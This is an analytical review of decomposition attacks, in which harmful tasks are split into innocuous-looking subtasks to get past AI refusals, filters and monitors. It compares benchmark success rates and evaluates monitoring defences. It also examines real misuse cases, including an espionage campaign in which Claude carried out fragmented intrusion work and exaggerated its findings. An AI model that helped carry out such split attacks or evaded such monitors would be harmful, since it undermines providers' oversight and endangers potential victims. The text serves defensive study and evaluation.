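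Small error rates add up over several steps, as in the ten-step chemical procedure. But success did not fall consistently as the number of subtasks rose, so accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. The tasks with more subtasks may have been easier in other ways.

Of GPT-5-mini's 198 execution failures, 57% first went wrong in the last third of the subtask sequence. The attack sent the subtasks in a fixed order and did not adapt to errors. A real attacker could watch the results, correct a rejected command and try again, so these success rates may underestimate what such an attacker could achieve.

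The newest models did not score highest. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and Claude Opus 5's was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Kothamasu and colleagues, who read the records, attribute these gaps to "overthinking". Refusals mattered at least as much for the OpenAI pair, since GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate was 11 points higher than GPT-5-mini's. For the Claude pair, refusals account for about 8 of the 25 points.

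Overthinking or caution short of refusal might explain the rest. The study counts a refusal only when the agent explicitly declines. If an agent became suspicious and did a subtask in a harmless way, or kept investigating until it ran out of steps, the study would count that as an error. Telling these cases apart would require reading the failed attempts systematically. The newer models were also run only once each, which is weak evidence for any explanation.

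### How reliable the checks are

About 75% of the roughly 1,030 checks use fixed rules, such as testing whether a particular row is in a database. In another 13%, a program extracts a document or message and GPT-4o judges its content. The remaining 12% depend entirely on GPT-4o's judgment of what the agent did. One author graded 150 of the model-judged checks and agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of them.

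Full success depends on the model's judgment more than these shares suggest. There are 259 model-judged checks for 253 tasks, about one per task, and a single failed check turns a full success into a partial one. With disagreement on 9% of these checks, the success rates could be off by several percentage points in either direction. An error of that size would not cast doubt on a rise from 0% to 68%, but it might matter for some of the smaller differences between agents.

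The share of checks passed is a poor measure of harm, and full success is a better one, because an agent can pass checks on tasks it refuses. Claude Opus 5 refused 244 of the 253 whole tasks but still passed 13.7% of all the checks. The other nine tasks can account for only about 4% of the checks, assuming they had a typical number each, so passes on refused tasks must make up roughly a tenth of all the checks. Either the agent did some of the work before declining, or the system already met some of the conditions.

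### The missing baseline

To show that their tasks were difficult, Kothamasu and colleagues gave them to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It refused no tasks, but it didn't fully complete any. They gave it only whole tasks, so they didn't test whether it could do the subtasks that an attacker would otherwise send to a stronger model.

Llama's score of zero therefore doesn't show that an attacker needs a safeguarded agent. The 68% partly reflects GPT-4o's work in planning the steps, and a weak model following the same plan would have had the same help.

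The study's two open-weight agents give some idea of the missing figure. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which activates only 3.3 billion of its parameters at a time and hardly ever refused a subtask, completed 32.0% of the split tasks. Compared with that rate, GPT-5-mini adds about 36 percentage points and Claude Opus 5 about 11.

GLM-5.3, a much larger open-weight model, completed 53.0% of split tasks, more than either of the newest closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol (48.2%) and Claude Opus 5 (42.7%). The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance, since each rate from a single run has a standard error of about 3 points. Still, an attacker able to run GLM-5.3 would have gained at most about 15 points by using any of the closed models tested. That attacker could also remove GLM-5.3's refusals and skip the splitting, which the study did not test.

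### The same agents on other tasks

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, took 365 harmful tasks, most of them from existing safety tests, and had Claude 4.5 Sonnet turn each into a conversation of two to seven requests. The agents could use a web browser, a terminal, files, databases and a note-taking service. Spreading the tasks over several turns raised the attack success rate by an average of 16 percentage points across six models, ranging from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 judged whether the agent had completed each task and agreed with human graders about 94% of the time.

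Only 30.4% of these conversations, about 111, split the task into subtasks. The other 69.6% leave the task whole but add a layer of indirection, so the average rise mixes two kinds of attack. Li and colleagues divide each kind into attacks that manipulate data files and attacks that manipulate the state of the system. The two types of splitting succeeded 67.9% and 73.7% of the time, and the two types of indirection 69.9% and 72.2%. Claude chose the method to suit each task, so these figures can't show whether splitting works better than indirection on the same task.

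DecompBench's splitting procedure uses two techniques that Li and colleagues class as indirection. Some of the fall in refusals on DecompBench may therefore come from concealing the harmful part instead of dividing the task.

Li and colleagues also lengthened the conversations for 70 of the tasks, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the agent. Inserting simple, unrelated requests between the original ones raised the success rate, so long conversations seem to make the agent less careful even when the task is divided the same way. Splitting the tasks into smaller steps raised the rate too, and its effect was consistently larger. DecompBench avoids the effect of conversation length by clearing the conversation each time.

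Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on Li and colleagues' tasks, which allows the closest comparison between the two test sets.

| Agent | Test set | Refused, whole | Refused, after transformation | Success, whole | Success, after transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Li and colleagues | 46.0% | 24.4% | 32.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | DecompBench | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
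| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Li and colleagues | 54.5% | 19.5% | 31.8% | 44.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DecompBench | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Li and colleagues | 20.3% | 7.4% | 29.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | DecompBench | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

For the two closed models, success rose by 68 points on DecompBench and by 13 to 16 on the other set, so the size of the effect clearly depends on the tasks. DecompBench's whole tasks are more openly harmful, so refusals keep the agents' scores on them further below what the agents can do. Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that their subtasks are also more harmless, which would explain why fewer refusals remained after splitting. This seems plausible, but the sets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

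Of the three models, Qwen3-Coder-30B had the highest success rate on Li and colleagues' transformed tasks and the lowest on DecompBench's. A model's tendency to comply seems to matter more on the first set, and its ability more on the second.

Even studies that use the same tasks can define success differently. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reuses Li and colleagues' tasks with six smaller models, but counts an attack as successful if the final reply is not a refusal, even if the agent tried the task and failed. Under that rule, Qwen3-Coder-30B would score at least 98% on DecompBench's split tasks instead of 32%.

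### Attacks based on real campaigns

DecompBench's tasks are invented, whereas *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) started from public reports of 24 real cyber campaigns. Investigators had directly observed attackers using AI in 13 of these. In five others, AI use was inferred or appeared only in malware that nobody had seen in an actual attack, and in the remaining six it was unconfirmed. The team rebuilt the parts of each campaign that a single agent could attempt. Claude Opus divided these into 4 to 16 fragments per campaign, and a second author compared the result with the original report. The team then made 100 variations of each campaign by changing details such as file names and addresses, for a total of 25,400 fragments.

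Every fragment goes to the model as a separate request with no shared history. Mehta and colleagues tested each set of fragments in two ways before accepting it. First, a judge model had to allow each fragment when shown it alone. If it didn't, another model reworded the fragment, for up to ten rounds. Second, an agent carried out the whole set in a sandbox, an isolated system with simulated tools and fake targets, and another model checked whether the original goal had been met.

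The second test is necessary because a request reworded until it looks harmless may no longer prompt the agent to do anything. When a set failed in the sandbox, the researchers found the faulty fragment, repaired it by hand and ran both tests again.

FragBench has no attack success rate comparable to DecompBench's, because the researchers repaired or left out every set of fragments that didn't work. The released sets show that people with access to the agent's logs can turn FragBench's campaigns into working fragments, but not how often an attacker would succeed at the first attempt.

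The percentages that Mehta and colleagues do report come from the first test. Rewording raised the share of fragments that the judge allowed from about 60% to nearly 100%. With Claude Opus 4.6 as both judge and rewriter, it rose by 26.5 points to 97.4%. These are rates for single fragments, and an attack needs all of its fragments. For an attack with ten fragments, and assuming independent verdicts, the chance that the judge allows every one is

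$$0.709^{10} \approx 3\% \quad \text{before rewording and} \quad 0.974^{10} \approx 77\% \quad \text{afterwards.}$$

Verdicts on fragments of the same campaign are probably correlated, so the true figures will differ. The calculation still shows why a judge that misses most fragments can interrupt most attacks, and why rewording matters so much to the attacker. It does not measure whether the agent would then complete the work. The judges were models asked to classify a prompt, and they may behave differently when a user asks them to do the task.

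Mehta and colleagues also trained detectors on the agents' logs, with links between related sessions. The detectors' overall F1 scores, which account for both missed attacks and false alarms, were between 0.88 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The harmful logs came from real runs in the sandbox, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the harmless ones, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell real logs from invented ones. The researchers matched the two sets on several features, such as length, but acknowledge that other differences could remain.

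### Fraud, and the effect of a stated purpose

A study by the UK's AI Security Institute mostly measures something other than the effect of splitting, though it can look like further evidence that splitting works. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, tested 14 models on romance scams, the impersonation of company executives, and identity theft. The models only wrote text and had no tools for carrying out a fraud. Each scenario consisted of 12 fixed prompts in one conversation, two for each of six stages of the crime, which the team developed with police and policy experts.

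The researchers compared prompts that openly stated a criminal purpose with prompts that requested the same information for an apparently legitimate one. They call the second version a decomposition attack, but both versions split the fraud into the same 12 parts, so the difference in results shows the effect of the stated purpose. To measure the effect of splitting, they would also have needed to ask for the whole fraud in a single prompt.

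GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first measured whether the answer contained usable material, with 1 for a refusal, 2 for generic information and 4 for something ready to use. The second measured how far the answer went beyond what an ordinary web search would find, though the team relied on experts' estimates of this rather than actual searches. Hiding the criminal purpose raised the average score by 0.86 on the first scale and 1.20 on the second. Still, across all conditions, 88.5% of answers scored only 1 or 2 for usable material, and 5.6% scored 4 or more.

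The largest effect was on identity theft, whose prompts were more technical. The average score for usable material rose from 1.17, which is almost complete refusal, to 1.89, so the typical answer was still no better than generic even with a harmless stated purpose.

The two models with deliberately weakened safety training did better, scoring 4 or more for usable material in 22.5% of their answers. When the criminal purpose was hidden, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average for usable material, 3.26, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.45. A different unrestricted version of the same small Llama had completed none of DecompBench's whole tasks. Drafting material for a scam evidently takes much less ability than operating several of a company's systems. An attacker who already has the small model seems to have little reason to split up drafting work for a safeguarded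 one.

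## What changes when the provider examines many requests together

Nearly all the success rates so far come from attacks on systems that examined each subquery alone, including those tested by Glukhov and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, and Kothamasu and colleagues. This design suits tests of refusals and filters, which mostly work on one request or one conversation at a time. But a real provider usually receives requests through accounts, so it can keep them, look for patterns across them, and limit or close a suspicious account.

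A decomposition attack gives such a provider several requests to examine, while a jailbreak may need only one. If the robot builder asks about batteries, motors and light sensors in a single afternoon, the engineer may well guess the purpose. But this works only if the engineer knows that the same person asked all three questions, and if not too many other people ask about the same things for other reasons. Most of the defences below depend on how well a provider can meet these two conditions.

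### A limit on what all the answers reveal

One approach doesn't try to identify attackers at all. Glukhov and colleagues proposed limiting what anybody can learn from the model, and called this *information censorship*. It uses the leakage measure from their multiple-choice experiments, averaged over all the answers the model might give. A provider meets the limit $\varepsilon$ for $k$ answers if

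$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[\text{leakage after } k \text{ answers}] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the maximum covers every set of $k$ questions and every starting belief that the provider wants to guard against.

No provider could check every combination of questions, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound that needs only single answers. If no single answer leaks more than $\varepsilon_1$ on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{leakage after } k \text{ answers}] \le k\,\varepsilon_1 + D,$$

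where $D$ measures how much the answers depend on one another. It is zero if the answers are independent once we take the attacker's starting beliefs into account.

A provider can meet the limit for single answers by refusing at random, an idea that Glukhov and colleagues adapted from a method for protecting people's privacy in surveys. The provider passes on the model's answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something useless, such as a blank. If the most revealing answer possible would leak $L$ on average, the right probability is

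$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon_1}{L},\, 1\right).$$

Suppose the provider wants 12 answers to leak at most 0.6 nats in total, and $D$ is zero. Each answer may then leak at most 0.05 nats. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 nats, $t$ is 0.1, so the provider returns a blank nine times out of ten.

Honest users get the same blanks as attackers, so wherever the provider uses this mechanism, the model keeps only a share $t$ of its usefulness, or 10% in the example. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any mechanism that meets the requirement, an honest user can learn a lot only if their question is far from every harmful one, or if the answers would push an attacker towards harmless conclusions. For example, a toxicologist whose work overlaps heavily with a poisoner's questions can learn little more than the poisoner is allowed to.

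The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because it limits only the average leakage. In the example, an attacker choosing among four options could become certain of the right answer in 43% of attempts and learn nothing in the others, and the average leakage would still be 0.6 nats. To set $t$, the provider would need to know the most that any attacker could learn from any answer to any question. Nobody knows how to calculate this for a real model. Glukhov and colleagues did not test the mechanism.

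The limit holds for a given number of answers, so the provider has to know how many one attacker has received. Apart from that count, the mechanism doesn't use a user's history. The proof covers attackers who ask in separate conversations, and the chance of a blank can't depend on what the user asked before. Harmless users therefore get blanks too, because any user could be an attacker. A provider that could recognise suspicious histories could restrict only the users who produced them.

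### Ranking prompts and ranking users

Brown and colleagues tested how well a provider could do this, using the questions from their BSD test set. They report the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Brown and colleagues counted subqueries made from BSD questions as harmful and those made from WMDP questions, which models rarely refuse, as harmless. They ran the same test on jailbreak prompts made from the two sets.

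| What the detector judges | Detector | AUC, subqueries | AUC, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Single prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B, after training | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Users | Llama Guard 3 8B, after training | 0.79 | – |
| Users | Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | – |

As released, the filter ranked subqueries only slightly better than chance. Training it on a fifth of the prompts helped, but that test favors the filter, because the same small model wrote the attacks in both the training and the test prompts. Low scores are also partly to be expected under the composition argument, since a truly harmless subquery looks like any other question on its subject. The trained filter's score of 0.76 suggests that the subqueries could still be told apart from the other questions, perhaps by a hint of the harmful purpose or perhaps just by topic.

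Brown and colleagues judged users by their histories of 10 to 400 prompts. The trained filter scored every prompt, and a second model read up to 30 of the most suspicious ones together and decided whether the user was harmful. When the trained filter did both jobs, using the history raised AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. When Llama 3 70B did the second job, it raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. The history therefore helped mainly when a more capable model read it. Attackers who adapt to the monitor lower these figures.

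The researchers drew the prompts in each history at random, so the histories may look quite different from the record of one person working on one task. The test also assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one stable account. Brown and colleagues suggest that stronger identity or payment checks would make this assumption more realistic.

### What a flag is worth when attackers are rare

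AUC doesn't depend on how many attackers there are, but the value of a flag does. Imagine a service with a million users, of whom one in 10,000 is an attacker. Its monitor catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It therefore flags 80 of the 100 attackers and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest users. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.8\%,$$

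or about one in 126. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one honest user in 12,500.

This hypothetical monitor is also much better than the ones in the table. If the suspicion scores of attackers and honest users follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users has an AUC of about 0.99. A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would then catch only about 21% of attackers at the same false-flag rate.

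Such a monitor is still useful, because a flagged user is about 80 times as likely to be an attacker as a user picked at random. A flag is therefore a good reason to look more closely at an account, though not a good reason to close it. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first, 64 attackers and about 100 honest users would still be flagged, so 39% of the remaining flags would be right. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however, since an honest toxicologist flagged by one monitor will probably be flagged by the next.

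### Watching one conversation

Monitors do best when the whole attack takes place in a single conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. In October they published about 6,200 conversations, covering decomposition attacks and attacks in which a tool's output contains malicious instructions. The main decomposition set had 582 harmful conversations and 583 harmless ones.

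The subtasks came from DecomposedHarm, a collection by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. The same group had also proposed lightweight monitors that repeatedly estimate, as a conversation grows, whether the user is pursuing a harmful goal. This design needs no account history, but it requires the attacker to keep the subtasks in one conversation. Liao and colleagues cite it as evidence that monitoring can work when the whole history is visible in one place. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, a simple version of the monitor reached an AUC of 0.945 on decomposition attacks. The best set-up, which also read the agent's messages, reached 0.96.

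A monitor that saw only the agent's current message reached 0.90, far above the 0.60 that Brown and colleagues found for single subqueries. This is probably because an agent has to carry out the harmful action itself, and a monitor can recognise that action. When an attacker only wants text, the harmful step happens on the attacker's own computer, where the provider can't see it.

Pramod and colleagues also measured whether monitors flag attacks at the right time. For each harmful conversation, they marked a window that begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the user's goal. With a threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations, most set-ups caught 78% to 96% of the attacks, but their first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of them. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. An early flag still stops the attack,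 so it is much better for security than a late one. But it often means that the monitor reacted to a preparatory step that was still harmless, and honest users take such steps too.

The monitors also did not reliably distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the set-ups that judged the agent's actions still flagged the conversation 28% to 48% of the time with most models. Whether these flags are errors depends on the provider's goal, since a provider looking for malicious users might want them.

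A false-alarm rate of 10% would be far too high for automatic blocking on a large service. If one in 10,000 users were an attacker, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct, even if the monitor caught 96% of attackers. The conversations are also synthetic. One model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote all the agent's messages and simulated the tools, and another model marked where harm began. When a different model repeated the marking on 40 conversations, it marked exactly the same message in 67.5% of them.

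### Searching across sessions

When the pieces of an attack arrive in separate sessions, the provider first has to find them. Two defences from 2026 search all users' past requests for ones that serve the same purpose as the new one. An ordinary text search would be inadequate because it looks for similar subjects, and requests that serve the same purpose can be about different subjects. For example, someone building a robot might ask about batteries and then about light sensors.

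*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, April 2026) makes the weakest assumption about identity. Its system uses only the text of the requests, without accounts, addresses or session records. It converts each request into a list of numbers that represents a point in space. Training moves requests that serve the same harmful goal closer together and away from harmless requests, so the pieces of an attack end up near each other even if their subjects differ. The system blocks a new request if it is close enough to an earlier one. A second, untrained converter reduces false alarms on common harmless requests.

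The researchers built a set of 3.62 million requests, which included pieces of 8,681 harmful goals and 250,625 harmless ones. The same three models split both kinds of goal, so that a monitor couldn't identify the attacks by their writing style. On goals that were not in the training data, TwinGate caught more than 76% of the harmful ones while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests caught a similar share of attacks but blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. The window monitor was at a disadvantage in this test because it is designed for one conversation, not a stream that mixes requests from thousands of users.

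A harmful goal counts as caught if TwinGate blocks at least one of its pieces. In one test, the first blocked piece was on average number 2.65 in the sequence, so the attacker had usually already received one or two answers and might not need the rest. In live attacks, TwinGate cut the attackers' success rate from about 99% to 9%, and to at most 18% when they knew how it worked.

The 0.2% is a rate per request, so somebody who sends 500 harmless requests can expect one wrong block. The rate could be higher on a large service, because the more requests the system stores, the more likely a new harmless request is to resemble one of them. The harmful goals came from four public collections of the kind used to test jailbreaks. Goals in these collections often resemble each other, so attacks on unfamiliar subjects may be harder to catch.

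Liao and colleagues published a similar defence in August. A very small model, with 22 million parameters, retrieves the past requests most likely to share the new one's purpose, and a larger model then judges all the requests together. The provider does not need to know who sent each request, but its store has to contain the other pieces, so the defence would miss any sent to a different provider.

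The researchers tested their small retrieval model on reworded subqueries from DecomposedHarm. It found 65% of the related subqueries among its first ten results, while the best of the larger retrieval models found 59%. When Llama 3.1 8B was the judging model, it recognised 50% of harmful subqueries with one retrieved request and 77% with five.

Better retrieval would not close the rest of the gap. Even when the researchers gave the judging models five requests that belonged to the same goal, the models missed between 22% and 38% of the harmful subqueries. In the test with five retrieved requests, about 91% of Llama's flags were right, but this figure, too, depends on how common attacks are. If half the subqueries in that test were harmful, Llama would have wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones, which is far too many for a service where attackers are rare.

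In another test, Liao and colleagues hid the subqueries among 50,000 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first search result was a related subquery 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when they added five requests for each subquery that covered similar subjects but had different goals. The number of other users therefore seems to matter less than how many of them ask about similar things. Liao and colleagues note that the defence would require storing and searching sensitive conversations, and they present it as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence.

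### When protection has to cost false blocks

Without accounts, a system such as TwinGate cannot directly distinguish one attacker who asks two related questions from two honest users who ask one each. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), which has the same lead author, shows that this problem limits every defence that relies on the record of requests.

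Requests can be grouped by what the provider can link, for instance through an account, or by who ends up holding the answers. Suppose three accounts ask the engineer about batteries, motors and light sensors. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to three people who will meet tomorrow and build a robot. The provider's record is identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the record can tell them apart.

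The paper then considers an imaginary defender with every advantage that the record allows. This defender sees all past requests, knows exactly which accounts the service can link, has unlimited computing power, and knows which piece of which harmful task each request would supply. How well it can do depends on the honest users who ask for the same pieces. If they are regulars with recognisable histories and the attack comes from newcomers, the defender can restrict newcomers with little effect on honest users. If honest requests also come from newcomers, the defender has to treat honest and malicious newcomers alike, so any extra protection blocks more honest requests. The favourable case also assumes that the attacker has a fixed plan and makes a single attempt, and the paper proves that this case disappears without that assumption.

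Suppose an attack needs four pieces, and the provider can't distinguish the attacker's requests from honest ones, so it blocks a random share $b$ of all requests for such pieces. The attacker gets all four with probability $(1-b)^4$. Blocking 1% of requests leaves the attacker a 96% chance of success. To cut that chance to 50%, the provider would have to block about 16% of requests, including honest ones.

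Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten defensive policies on 91 tasks, which needed about four pieces each, or 365 in total. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of these and 0.5% of unrelated requests. All ten policies, including one that knew exactly which piece each request would supply, either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded one of these limits.

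An adapted version of TwinGate was run under the same conditions. TwinGate's better results in April came from a test in which the harmless requests did not have to ask for the same things as the attacks. Which test is closer to a real service depends on how many honest users need the same things as attackers, which probably varies a great deal by subject. Questions about ordinary programming come from a vast number of honest users, while some questions in advanced chemistry may come from very few.

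The result doesn't apply to a provider that has evidence beyond the record of requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers. Identity checks would reduce privacy and access. A provider can control how an answer is used only while the work stays on its own systems, as it may with an agent but not with text that a user copies elsewhere.

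## Recorded cases of misuse split into smaller requests

Some providers also publish accounts of real attacks. Such an account is evidence of a decomposition attack only if the user split the task to keep the model from recognising its purpose. A series of harmless-looking requests isn't enough, because users give models almost any long task in small parts, whether or not they intend misuse.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

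The best-known case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

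The group had built a system that divided each intrusion into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The system tracked the attack and collected the results across sessions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Besides splitting the task, the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive tests. In the full report, Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to cooperate. In a shorter summary, Anthropic mentions the splitting first and describes the two together as jailbreaking. Neither account shows how much each contributed. Mai and colleagues found that a legitimate-sounding purpose makes models more helpful even when the task is split the same way, so the false identity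 may account for much of Claude's cooperation.

It is also unclear who split up the attack. The summary says the attackers did, but the full report describes Claude itself as dividing the attack into tasks for other instances. If so, at least one instance must have seen much of the operation, though it was given a false description of it. The campaign would then combine a decomposition attack with a jailbreak. Kothamasu and colleagues cite it as a real-world decomposition attack, which is reasonable as long as "decomposition" doesn't imply that splitting alone got past the safeguards.

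The handful of intrusions among 30 targets isn't comparable to the attack success rates in the experiments. Anthropic doesn't report how many requests Claude refused, and nobody knows how many of the same targets the group would have breached without Claude. That number may not have been low, because the group relied mostly on standard open-source security tools. Claude also sometimes made the work harder, because it exaggerated its findings and reported stolen passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

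Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, which the company corrected the next day.) The detection supports monitoring across requests, but only against attackers who send many requests quickly. The group had also breached some organisations before Anthropic detected it.

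Critics faulted Anthropic's 13-page report for including none of the technical traces, such as file fingerprints and server addresses, that security companies normally release so others can search for the same attacker. That is no reason to think the campaign didn't happen, but Anthropic is the only source for both the attribution to China and the estimate of 80% to 90%.

### Job applications and the Las Vegas explosion

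Brown and colleagues give two other real cases as examples of decomposition, and neither fits well.

The first is a set of fraudulent job applications, one of the ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025). People using false identities applied for remote technical jobs, in a way that resembled schemes linked to North Korea. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes how the applicants used ChatGPT to write résumés, answer application questions, complete coding assignments and prepare replies for interviews. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes a North Korean employment scheme.

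Brown and colleagues describe the applicants as avoiding refusal by splitting the task of getting a job under a false identity into harmless requests. OpenAI's account mentions no refusals and no attempt to split the task to avoid them. Applying for a job already consists of separate steps, and an honest applicant would ask for help with them in the same order. The case shows that a provider may need to look at many requests together to recognise fraud. It is not evidence that splitting defeated a safeguard, or that the applicants needed a capable model, since much weaker ones can write a résumé. OpenAI says it could not determine whether the schemes succeeded.

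The second case is the explosion of a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, which killed one person and injured seven. Drawing on press reports, Brown and colleagues say the perpetrator asked ChatGPT factual questions about explosives, ammunition and fireworks law rather than how to build a bomb. They consider this an example of a harmful task split into harmless queries.

But he may have asked these questions simply because he wanted the answers. Nothing in their account suggests that he first tried a direct request, expected a refusal or chose his questions to hide a plan. An ordinary web search would probably have answered most of them, so the chatbot probably added little or nothing to what he could have done without it. The case shows that people planning violence use chatbots, but it is not evidence of a decomposition attack.

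### Later cases of deliberate splitting

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives clearer examples from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists four operations in which individual requests did not reveal their purpose, but Anthropic describes deliberate splitting only in the first two.

| Case | How the purpose stayed hidden | What the safeguards did | Reported result |
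|---|---|---|---|
| Spying tools aimed at people in Iran | Projects divided into harmless-looking programming requests | Refused nine in ten openly malicious requests but were less consistent with fragments | Claude used to build and test tools, not to run live operations |
| Guided weapons, northern Yemen | Work spread over many sessions, with the goal left out | Blocked many requests, but not all | One rocket test, which apparently failed |
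| Buying goods for Russian defence customers | Each request was ordinary office work | Not reported | At least one order described as shipped |
| Dating apps run by concealed AI personas | Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play | Almost no refusals | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

The Iranian case comes closest to an experiment, because Anthropic compares the same user's open requests with the fragmented ones. The refusal rate of about 90% for open requests is close to what Kothamasu and colleagues measured for whole tasks. Anthropic gives no rate for the fragments and says only that safeguards performed "less consistently". It's unclear whether "nine out of ten" is a rounded share or a count. If the user made only ten open requests, the underlying refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

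The group in Yemen was one of four that used Claude to write software for weapons. Anthropic says that these groups split their work across many sessions to conceal what they were building, and that they already had the necessary expertise and hardware. They therefore met the main condition of the composition argument, that the user knows the plan and which parts to request. They lacked programming labour, and much weapons programming resembles programming for civilian machines. After the failed test, the group in Yemen returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, but says the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

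In the other two cases, the requests may have looked harmless because the work was made up of ordinary tasks. Somebody arranging an illegal purchase has to request quotes and compare suppliers, as any buyer does. As with deliberate splitting, the provider has to infer the purpose from many requests. The difference still matters for judging attacks, because a user who splits a task on purpose can change the pieces when the model refuses one.

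Some attackers also divide work just to get it done faster. In another case in the 2026 report, Chinese-speaking operators had one agent split reconnaissance among many others running in parallel. Programmers with no harmful purpose use agents in the same way, so a lead agent handing out small tasks is weak evidence that someone is trying to hide something.

### Biological research

The 2026 report also contains five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic doesn't describe splitting in any of them. It says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of such research on its own platform. If that is right, no company had published a biological example of a decomposition attack on its own platform as of September 2026. The report has no separate section on chemical weapons, although two of the five cases concern toxins.

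The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and the company does not claim that they intended harm. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, calls the findings "chilling examples". But Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

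One case resembles the model pairs that Jones and colleagues tested. A platform serving life scientists used Claude for the requests it would answer and sent the ones Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model. However, nobody had to disguise a harmful task as harmless pieces, because the second model received the refused requests unchanged.

In another case, the user did not need to split the task. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. When research has both peaceful and military uses, the whole task may look legitimate.

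Where the filters did block a subject, at least one researcher turned to weaker models as a result. This person exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's least capable models over several weeks. By Anthropic's own assessment, the help was mostly clerical, but that doesn't show what the researcher might have obtained from a stronger model by splitting the request into smaller ones.

### Collecting answers to train other models

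Kaunismaa and colleagues showed in laboratory experiments that harmless answers from a safeguarded model can make an unrestricted one more dangerous. Anthropic reports that other companies are collecting its models' answers on a large scale. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. That is about 30,000 times the 5,000 answers used in the main chemistry experiment.

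The campaigns were apparently meant to build better general models, since the exchanges dealt mainly with programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic says its own research found that such training can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. This agrees with the chemistry results, but Anthropic gives no figures here and has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. The campaigns show that people can collect enough answers for the training method, but not that anybody has used it to prepare a weapon.

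### What company reports leave out

These accounts show that some attackers have deliberately split up their work on espionage, spying software and weapons software. Researchers can also build tests from the accounts, as the FragBench team did. The accounts can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many people tried.

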